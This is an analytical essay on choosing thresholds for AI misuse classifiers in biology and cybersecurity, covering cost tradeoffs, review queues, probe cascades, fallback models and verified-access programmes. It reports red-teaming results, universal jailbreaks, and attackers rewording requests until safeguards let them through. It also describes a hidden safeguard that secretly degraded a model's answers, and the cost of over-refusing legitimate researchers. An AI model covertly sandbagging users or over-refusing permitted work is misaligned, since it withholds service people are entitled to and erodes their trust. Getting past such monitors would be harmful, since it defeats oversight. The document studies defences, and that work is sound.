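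Attackers' ability to retry is the least convincing reason for a looser threshold, because it can also justify a stricter one. Suppose the company bans an account after 50 independent attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the attacker succeeds before the ban about 40% of the time. Reducing that chance to 0.1% lowers the attacker's success rate to about 5%. When persistent attackers face a ban, a small improvement in recall can prevent a large share of their successes.

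Any classifier's scores may also be inaccurate at such small probabilities. If a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 90% corresponds to a 90% chance that a request is harmful only where half of all requests are harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 11,000. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by 10 would leave the area under the ROC curve unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4%.

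Checking the scores directly is rarely practical. To confirm that fewer than one in a million requests in a group are harmful, staff would have to label about 3 million of them without finding a harmful one. A company can therefore trust a classifier's ranking of requests much more than the probabilities attached to them. This uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring the risk, since the true probability could be higher than the score as easily as lower.

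### Fixing a false-alarm budget

According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors rarely use Pauker and Kassirer's rule because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those at which doctors treat patients. AI developers often set a maximum tolerable false positive rate instead, then look for the classifier that catches the most misuse at that rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their limit of 0.1% on WildChat. Swets and colleagues list this as a legitimate goal when someone can say that one false positive rate is acceptable and anything higher is not.

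A fixed limit on false alarms lets developers compare classifiers without agreeing on the cost of a catastrophe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* allowed each detector to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. Its probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Because both detectors had the same limit, the probe's advantage can't come from a looser threshold.

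The share of sessions a classifier flags depends on the population. A threshold that flags up to 5% of sessions chosen for their difficulty would normally flag a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. Three of Anthropic's systems, calibrated to 0.1% on WildChat, flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of the company's own traffic. The rate among biologists or security workers can also be much higher than the average, so these groups need their own limits.

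A budget also implies a value for L, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose that raising the budget from 0.05% to 0.06% would catch 1 more harmful request a day and block 1,000 more legitimate ones. A company that declines to raise it is treating a miss as less than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If it also says publicly that a miss would be a catastrophe, it should be able to explain why it kept the lower budget.

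In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary requests and 5 to the miss rate. They had first given the miss rate a weight of 1, but raised it because that led to too many misses. The table compares the results for one probe design.

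| | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plainly worded attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The higher weight roughly halved the misses on plainly worded attacks and more than tripled the false alarms. In the example service, it would catch about 8 more of the 100 harmful requests each day and block about 49,000 more legitimate ones each day, or about 6,000 for each additional harmful request it caught.

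These weights apply to error rates rather than to individual mistakes, so their effect depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a weight of 50 on false alarms and 5 on misses treats a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, although the weights can be misread as making a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio is about 100. Someone who uses the same weights for a service with a different base rate is therefore making a different judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

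A fixed budget works well for choosing between classifiers but poorly for deciding how strict to be, because it doesn't change when the model becomes more dangerous or attacks become more common. A company that uses one should also work out the cost ratio the budget implies and check whether that ratio is defensible.

### When a person has to act on the flag

So far, a flag has stopped the request automatically. If the flag only alerts a reviewer, misuse continues unless the reviewer responds correctly:

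effective detection = recall × chance of a correct response

Suppose a low threshold has 95% recall but produces so many flags that reviewers respond correctly to only 40% of the true positives. A higher threshold has 85% recall, and reviewers respond correctly to 80% of the true positives.

| Threshold | Recall | Correct response | Effective detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 40% | 38% |
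| High | 85% | 80% | 68% |

The higher threshold stops far more misuse, despite its lower recall. The low threshold would be the better choice only if reviewers using it responded correctly to more than about 72% of true flags.

The response rates here are assumptions. Hospital studies found that response rates vary greatly, but they don't give a formula for how much each extra false alarm lowers them. A company has to measure its own reviewers' response rates, for instance by adding known harmful cases to the queue at different flag rates.

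This argument doesn't apply to automatic blocks, which don't depend on reviewers and so aren't weakened by alarm fatigue. With an automatic block, the low threshold stops 95% of harmful requests and the high one stops 85%. Frequent false alarms are still a reason to raise the threshold, because they block legitimate requests.

Many flags both block an answer and start a review that could lead to a ban. A single low threshold for both would stop 95% of harmful requests but lead to action on only 38% of them. The company can avoid this by using a low threshold for blocking and a higher one for sending flags to staff.

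Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper describes a similar arrangement in medicine, with two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test in between. Kramár and colleagues used the same idea in a system that relied on the probe when its score was very low or very high and sent the remaining requests to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower estimated error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

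The costs determine how wide the middle band of requests to check should be. Suppose wrongly blocking a request costs c = 1, allowing a harmful one costs L = 1,000, and a check always gives the right answer. An automated check that costs 0.1 is then worthwhile for any request with a probability of harm between 1 in 10,000 and 90%. A human check that costs 5 is never worthwhile for a single request, because wrongly blocking it costs only 1. A human check can be worthwhile before a ban, since wrongly banning a customer might cost several hundred.

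### Sizing the review queue

If a classifier sends 5,000 flags a day to staff and each reviewer can handle 100, the company needs 50 reviewers on duty every day. If they each work five days a week, it has to employ 70, before allowing for holidays and illness. At the older classifier's 38,000 flags a day, it would need 380 on duty.

The figure of 100 flags a day per reviewer may be optimistic. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer would have less than five minutes for each flag, which may be enough to recognize a student's homework but not to assess a virology protocol. If each flag took half an hour, a reviewer could handle 16 a day and the company would need 313 people on duty.

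A review team that can only just handle the average number of flags will fall behind. If 50 reviewers clear 5,000 flags a day and 5,500 arrive, the backlog grows by 500 a day, and after ten days a new flag waits a full day for review. Managers may then press reviewers to work faster, which is likely to lower the share of flags they handle correctly.

A company with a fixed staff can work backward from its review capacity to a threshold. Twenty reviewers can handle 2,000 flags a day, which is 0.02% of 10 million requests, so the threshold for review should flag no more than that. If the company sets the threshold for automatic blocks the same way, the amount of misuse it stops will depend on the size of its review team.

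### Why biology and cybersecurity need separate thresholds

Rarer misuse calls for a higher threshold, and more severe misuse calls for a lower one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000,000 requests is a harmful biology request and missing one is as bad as 1,000,000 false alarms, while 1 in 10,000 is a harmful cyber request and missing one is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The best threshold is then where the ROC curve has a slope of about 1 for biology and about 10 for cybersecurity. The company should keep lowering the biology threshold until an extra percentage point of false positive rate adds only one point of recall, but should stop lowering the cyber threshold when it adds only ten. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, the company should accept more false alarms in biology, even though harmful requests are 100 times rarer there.

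| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of harmful requests | Very low, as far as anyone knows | Probably much higher |
| Severity of a miss | Usually none, but possibly mass deaths | Usually lost money, data or service, but worse if attackers disable power or water |
| Reversibility | Very low once a disease spreads | Often partial, through software fixes and backups |
| Value of the blocked work | Vaccines and medicines, often after years | Security fixes, sometimes within days |

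There is now strong evidence in both fields that models could help attackers, but the kind of evidence differs. For biology, it is mainly capability tests and assessments of intent. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This evidence supports a high value for L, but it provides little information about how often attackers use a public chatbot.

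Real attacks have also occurred in cybersecurity. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the GTG-1002 attack, which Anthropic reported in 2025, as evidence that failing to refuse can cause real harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* links a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026 to language models with strong cybersecurity skills. Some attackers may have used open-weight models, which a stricter classifier on a commercial model wouldn't affect.

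Misuse of the most capable models could cause larger losses. OpenAI tested Astra against a well-protected browser, and the model built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long term. Astra's skill also makes false alarms more harmful, because a defender who can't use the model loses more.

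One threshold may not suit all of cybersecurity. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of refusals, a model should always help analyse a flaw and never write a full exploit. Whether it should write proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real, depends on how easily someone could turn the code into a weapon and on a sensitivity level that the tester chooses. At the strictest level, the model should refuse all requests for such code. A company could likewise estimate L separately for each type of request.

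The 2026 refusal framework could help with those estimates. It scores a request on how much it contributes to an attack and how much damage the attack could do, which are the main parts of L. It also scores how much the request helps defenders, which belongs in c, and how often legitimate users make it, which affects the base rate. The fifth score is for technical complexity.

### A written justification

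A threshold should have a short written justification that someone outside the team can check. The example below is for a hypothetical company that wants to block requests for help attacking computer systems. The company receives 10 million requests a day and has identified three candidate thresholds through testing.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught per day | Legitimate requests blocked per day |
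|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.02% | 800 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 10,000 |
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 50,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one costs 80 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught. Moving from the middle to the low one costs 800. The middle threshold is therefore best if a miss is between 80 and 800 times as bad as a false alarm. The completed page might read:

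| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Requests from unverified users for working exploits, malware or attacks on live systems, as defined in version 3 of the cyber policy |
| Action | Send to a weaker model automatically and notify the user |
| Base rate | About 1,000 harmful requests a day (1 in 10,000), with a plausible range of 500 to 2,000 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $10 on average, for lost time and delayed security fixes, after allowing for the weaker model's answer |
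| Loss from a miss | $3,000 on average, with a plausible range of $1,000 to $7,000. Most misses cause no damage. The estimate excludes help available from other models |
| Choice | The middle threshold |
| How firm the choice is | Best if a miss costs $800 to $8,000. If there are only 500 harmful requests a day, the range is $1,600 to $16,000. If there are 2,000, it is $400 to $4,000 |
| Most affected users | Security professionals, who have 4% of their permitted requests blocked. The limit for this group is 5% |
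| Human review | Only flags above the high threshold: 2,800 a day, needing 28 reviewers on duty. Reviewers responded correctly to 80% of test cases, so about 640 harmful requests a day should lead to action on an account |
| Main weakness | Recall comes from attacks that testers wrote, and real attackers may do better |
| Approval | Head of safeguards, 1 December 2026, with objections from security customers attached |

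The most useful entry shows how firm the choice is. The central estimate of $3,000 per miss falls within all three ranges, so the company doesn't need a precise base rate to defend the middle threshold. But the high threshold would be better if a miss cost only $1,000 and there were 500 harmful requests a day. Someone who disagrees with the decision can therefore see which number to challenge.

A similar page for biology would probably not yield one threshold that is best across all plausible losses, because reasonable estimates of L could differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In that case, the company should record the range of estimates, the false-alarm budget it chose instead, the cost ratio that budget implies, and the name of the person who accepted it.

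## Reducing the cost of false alarms without missing more misuse

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A company can ease this tradeoff with a better classifier, which can catch the same share of harmful requests while blocking fewer legitimate ones. A fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive for the user. Identity checks let the company use a looser threshold for people who are unlikely to be attackers.

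### Anthropic's classifier cascade

The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. People competing for prizes found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and caused the 0.38% rise in refusals mentioned earlier.

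In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that examines most traffic only briefly. A probe scores Claude's internal activity while Claude writes an answer. This adds almost no computation because the probe uses numbers Claude has already computed. For one of Google's open models, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

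If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the prompt and answer together to a second classifier, a small Claude model trained for the job. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system flags the exchange only if the final score passes a second threshold. In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests and the system flagged about 0.05%. In the example service with 10 million requests a day, the probe would escalate about 550,000 for a second check, and about 545,000 of those would go through without the user noticing.

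The two stages need different thresholds. In an earlier version, which used two separate classifiers and no probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from past tests and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The first threshold has to be low because the second stage can't flag a harmful request it never receives. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second flags 97% of those, overall recall is about 95%.

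Combining the scores helps because the probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes. When one gives a harmless request an unusually high score, the other often doesn't, and the average stays below the threshold. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from past attacks, with every system set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the combination let fewer harmful answers through than either classifier alone. The researchers had chosen the weights using the same exchanges, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

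The probe's training also reduces false alarms. A flag cuts off the rest of Claude's answer, so one confident mistake can spoil a long answer. Training therefore weights the error at each token in proportion to the exponential of the probe's score there. A token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. In a harmless answer, the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight, so training lowers the high scores that would cause a false alarm. If a harmful answer begins innocently, most of the weight falls on the later part, so the probe doesn't learn to flag innocent openings.

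Scientists may benefit less than other users because the probe, which supplies more than half of the final score, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a separate flag rate for scientists using the finished system.

### Compute savings and red-teaming results

The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

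| System | Added compute, compared with the 2025 design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

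The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. It is about 40 times cheaper than the single classifier and 8 times cheaper than the two separate classifiers. In the two-classifier version, about 77% of the cost came from the first stage, which had to read all the traffic. The final system uses the probe for that stage instead.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the 2025 design's rate of 13 in 695,000 attempts, they would have found three or four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the final system is harder to break. The testers had some advantages over earlier ones, including sample questions with the grading criteria and a larger maximum prize, so comparing the counts could understate the improvement.

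No tester found a universal jailbreak that got all eight answers in that much detail. Testers in the prize programme for the two-classifier version had not found one either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not hold for cybersecurity. Even a good classifier can fail because of bugs in the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

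### What the 0.05% figure measures

Anthropic's summary of the research describes 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make it a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. The two rates are almost equal if 1 in 100,000 queries is harmful. But if 1 in 5,000 were harmful and the system caught 95% of them, 38% of its flags would be correct and the false positive rate would be about 0.031%.

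The paper also gives two figures for the 2025 design. The 0.38% figure is the rise in refusals that the original study measured in a small sample. The 0.073% figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version, which they set to flag 0.1% of WildChat and measured during its first week on live traffic.

Anthropic reports that the new system reduces flags by 87% compared with a rate of 0.38%, but the reduction is only 32% compared with 0.073%. The second comparison is fairer because both flag rates come from live traffic, although the systems ran at different times and protected different models. The two intermediate systems flagged even less than the final one.

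Most of the apparent fall in false alarms therefore happened before the researchers added the probe, or came from measuring something different. The probe's clearest benefit is its lower cost. Those savings can still reduce false alarms indirectly, because a company that checks 95% of its traffic almost for free can afford a more accurate classifier for the rest.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

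OpenAI's biology safeguards also begin with a check that takes little compute, but it tests whether content is related to biology rather than whether it is part of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this check as "a fast, topical classifier model." If the content is related to biology, a slower reasoning monitor examines whether it is dangerous.

People can usually agree on whether a text is about biology, so OpenAI can label test examples for the first stage with little dispute. But the filter sends both homework about cells and requests for weapons to the monitor, which then has to make every difficult decision. Anthropic's probe can release harmless biology at the first stage, but it can also release harmful biology by mistake. OpenAI's filter has a related weakness, because the monitor never examines biology requests that the filter fails to recognize.

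SecureBio's figure of 82.9% for Astra is a recent outside measure of OpenAI's safeguards. It includes refusals by the model itself and follows SecureBio's standard, so it isn't the monitor's recall. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's red-teaming results, which count successful attacks per thousand attempts by people who could keep trying.

### What a fallback saves and what it still costs

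A fallback lowers c, the cost of a false alarm in the cost rule. Suppose that wrongly refusing a request costs 10 and that refusing a harmful one prevents a loss of 3,000. The company should then refuse requests with more than about a 1 in 300 chance of being harmful. If a weaker model answers instead, a false alarm might cost only 3. The weaker model may give a wrongdoer some help, so suppose the fallback prevents a loss of only 2,700. The threshold for flagging then drops to about 1 in 900.

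A company that replaces refusals with fallbacks can therefore justify flagging more requests. Users may see more false alarms, although each one does less damage. This may help explain why Anthropic was willing to launch Fable 5 with such a large safety margin.

To reduce the harm from false alarms without missing misuse, the fallback model must be useful but not dangerous. Anthropic chooses it by subject. Flagged cyber requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of the long research projects that worry it most. The fallback models have their own safeguards and may block the request again. If someone tries to extract Claude's internal reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request without sending it to a fallback model.

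One false alarm can affect a whole conversation. After a fallback, the weaker model keeps answering until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose a weaker model.

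The user may also pay more. If a biology classifier blocks a request to Opus 5.5 before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A wrongly flagged virologist therefore pays for both the blocked request and the fallback model's answer, minus a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the new model. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked before any output, so a wrongly flagged security tester often pays only for the fallback answer.

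A fallback to another model can make researchers' results hard to reproduce. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company's blog, recommends recording the exact model, the time and every fallback, and repeating important analyses. Researchers who have to do all this may find a fallback almost as disruptive as a refusal.

### Notices, reasons and appeals

A good notice tells users what happened and what they can do about it. Anthropic displays a message after a fallback and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example notice that mentions a possible cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing the request if the flag seems wrong, and links to the application for verified access.

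Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a similar message from Anthropic's coding tool. The message named the cyber restriction, linked to an application form and suggested switching to an older model if the block kept happening. Users who read it can tell that a safeguard stopped their request and that the program isn't broken, but not why the request triggered the safeguard.

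Telling users the subject of a flag gives attackers little help. Identifying the exact phrase that caused it would help honest users more, but would also show attackers what to change. A reasonable compromise is to tell general users the subject and the available remedies, and to discuss the details only with users whose identity the company has checked.

The notice should also make clear whether a classifier or the model itself stopped the request. OpenAI distinguishes between messages from its safety systems, which can block, slow or reroute a request, and refusals by the model. Engineers can more easily find the part that failed if the user reports the exact message and the request's ID number.

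A company can also offer a safer version of the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a general user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, and the model instead offers tools for detecting whether a system is affected. These tools are enough for someone who only wants to know which computers to update, but they don't help someone who has to test whether the update works.

Anthropic accepts reports of wrong flags through a command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button on its website, and an appeal form for software developers. It uses the reports to adjust its classifiers, so an appeal may help with future requests more than with the one the user is waiting on. When a false alarm would make a user miss a deadline, a fast decision on the individual case would be more useful.

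### Why Anthropic reversed its invisible safeguards

For a few days in June 2026, Fable 5 had a hidden restriction on certain requests about developing advanced AI. When the system detected such a request, it could make the model less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a slightly retrained version of the model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

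Anthropic hid the safeguard to limit false alarms. Someone who can see when a safeguard triggers can test different wordings until one gets through. The developer then has to cover a wider range of requests, which catches more legitimate work. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker less to learn from, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, release the model sooner and expect very few false positives.

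When Anthropic replaced the restriction with a visible fallback, it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Developers using the API would also receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that until it improved the classifiers, the visible version would cause more false positives.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, thinks a visible fallback is better than a hidden change even if it triggers ten times as often, because hidden changes make far more people suspect sabotage than they affect. On 10 million requests, this would mean about 30,000 visible fallbacks instead of 3,000 hidden changes. He suggests, hypothetically, that users might worry about sabotage on 3% of queries. People were still suspicious of Claude in November, which is some evidence for his view.

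People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the company loses reports that would help it find errors. Anthropic's 0.03% was an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, and users couldn't check how many of those actions were mistaken.

Secrecy is easier to justify when a visible block would help someone build a weapon. But a company can keep its detection methods secret while telling users that a safeguard was triggered, as Anthropic does for biology and cybersecurity.

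### Verified access as a change in base rate

The same request can be much more likely to be harmful when it comes from one person than from another. Suppose a harmful cyber request is 100 times as likely as a legitimate one to receive a certain score. If 1 in 10,000 requests from general users is harmful, a request with that score has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in a million requests from verified users is harmful, the chance is about 0.01%.

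If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block requests with more than a 0.1% probability of misuse. The general user's request is above that threshold and the verified user's is below it, so the company should block the first and allow the second, even though the wording, the classifier score and the harm from each kind of error are the same. The company can therefore loosen the safeguard for verified users without accepting more risk per request.

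The effect of verification on the base rate depends on who applies as well as on how good the checks are. Suppose the checks reject 99% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones. If 1 applicant in 10,000 is malicious, about 1 approved user in 800,000 will be. But a programme that loosens safeguards is attractive to attackers. If 1 applicant in 100 is malicious, about 1 approved user in 7,900 will be, and the verified group could be slightly more dangerous than the general public.

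Verifying users can also change how much harm each kind of error does. A professional whose work depends on the model loses more from a false alarm, which supports a looser threshold. But a malicious insider at a laboratory or security company may be able to do more damage with an answer than a beginner could, which is a reason to make the threshold stricter.

### Who qualifies and what stays blocked

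OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026. The table combines OpenAI's published rules with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant to allow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Assessing flaws, analysing malware, checking that fixes work |
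| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, normally up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, normally up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

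The checks become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an individual shows government identification and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization verifies its business. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a penetration testing firm needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

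Even at the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. In May, OpenAI said that its standard verified access still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Both companies restrict their programmes to authorized work and warn that approved users may still be wrongly blocked.

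Developers can relax safeguards for only some of an approved customer's requests. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default in its coding app, and users turn it on when they need it. Anthropic lets companies assign access to particular teams, so an employee who writes ordinary software keeps the standard safeguards. These limits also reduce what an attacker gains by stealing an employee's account.

OpenAI has also trained models for this work. It says one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not significantly more capable. A verified user may need both a looser classifier and a more permissive model, because the model could still refuse requests that the classifier allows.

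The biology programmes rely more on institutions. Anthropic accepts organizations doing legitimate life sciences research into its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets them use its most capable models for internal research. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only in September 2026, but by November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities.

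OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* permits work such as vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching if the institution has authorized the work and the customer's approved application describes it.

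A penetration tester can name the client who authorized a test. Biologists usually have no such client, and the nearest substitute is their institution's biosafety review. This review can confirm that a project is genuine and supervised, but it can't guarantee that nobody will later misuse the results.

### Delay

Getting access takes too long for a company that has just discovered a break-in. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. After approval, access to Mythos through a cloud provider takes about five more business days.

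However, the delay occurs only once, while a strict classifier may interrupt the same professional every day. Helton received approval a few days after registering. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower tier they qualify for while Anthropic reviews their application, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

These are good replies for established security teams, which can apply before they need access. They are weaker for someone whose work has only just become relevant, such as a biologist responding to an outbreak. Fast, temporary access with a narrow scope and closer monitoring could help in such cases.

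### Exclusion of small and foreign teams

Individuals can't apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing, so a freelance tester may do the same work as a large firm but can't get the same access. Anthropic offers another route to small firms that lack the usual proof. They need a business registration at least one year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent report, contract document or client reference. A new firm or a single expert still can't qualify for Red Team Access this way.

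Location matters for Anthropic's programme as well as for Daybreak. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the applicant's access or compel the applicant to hand it over. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but considering them can count against an honest hospital because of national laws it cannot change.

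Both companies have offered subsidies to defenders. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access and support, with priority for water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Subsidies help organizations that can't pay, but only if they pass the eligibility checks.

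Another approach is to give people the results of a model's work without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build such services into their products.

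This approach reaches small teams with no security specialists, and it needs less trust in each user than direct access does. But a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to an attacker, especially one who can get someone else's code scanned. The approach also can't replace direct access for a penetration tester or a scientist whose next question depends on the last answer.

### Stolen accounts and gradual misuse

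A verified account is valuable to an attacker because it has looser safeguards. If attackers take over one of 10,000 verified accounts, they control 0.01% of them, however careful the original identity checks were.

Both companies therefore impose stricter login rules. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Anthropic already requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will ban long-lived keys and require a login method that resists phishing.

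These rules can lock out honest users. If someone with OpenAI's stricter security loses every sign-in method and recovery key, they may lose the account permanently. Someone with a valid recovery key still has to wait 48 hours.

Login rules also can't stop an approved user from turning to misuse. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes this point about biology and proposes a solution modeled on banks, which check a customer's identity and then watch for suspicious transactions. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would screen the biological sequences a model produces, and a third layer would monitor for activity that doesn't fit the declared research. A vaccine researcher could then ask how to grow a virus without being blocked, but the third layer would flag a long series of questions unrelated to the approved project.

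The proposal moves some false alarms from blocking to monitoring. Scientists often change direction for good reasons, so a monitor that flags every new idea would send reviewers many false alarms. These would still be less disruptive than blocked requests if the scientist could keep working during the review.

### Privacy

Monitoring verified users requires access to their data, which is often confidential. A penetration tester's conversations may describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, and a biologist's may contain unpublished results. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain data, and by default people review the programme's automated safety flags. The standard retention period for Mythos models is 30 days.

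Anthropic justifies retaining conversations by saying it has to detect misuse by people who have passed the checks. Without them, it would have trouble recognizing an attack split across several days, or investigating a stolen account after the owner reported it. This argument supports keeping data on users with looser safeguards better than it supports keeping data on everyone.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data on infrastructure they control, with automated safety checks running on it there. Until then, some customers who are already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption. Other firms could be unable to get verified access if their contracts forbid sharing a client's data. Their testers would then have to work with the standard safeguards and their false alarms.

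## Deciding when to relax or tighten a threshold

A company can make a classifier block less by raising the threshold, training a better classifier, or changing the policy so that the classifier no longer has to stop certain requests. These changes can have very different effects on how much misuse the classifier misses.

Suppose a biology classifier blocks 1,000 requests a day, including 19 of the day's 20 harmful requests. The company then cuts the number of blocks by 85%.

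| | Blocks per day | Harmful requests caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Higher threshold | 150 | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Better classifier | 150 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Narrower policy | 150 | 11 of the 12 still prohibited | 92% |

The narrower policy seems to reduce recall very little because 8 of the 20 requests no longer count as harmful. If the classifier now lets those 8 through, recall measured against the old policy is only 55%. That may be fine if the company was wrong to prohibit them, but to judge this, outsiders need more than the 85% figure. They need recall before and after the change, measured on the same attacks and against the same version of the policy.

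### Fable 5's safeguards from June to November 2026

Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable models several times in five months, usually adjusting more than one thing at once.

| Date | Step | What Anthropic adjusted | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Broader biology policy, larger safety margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Return after the export controls | New cyber classifier, stricter on one technique | Technique blocked in over 99% of cases, more routine coding flagged |
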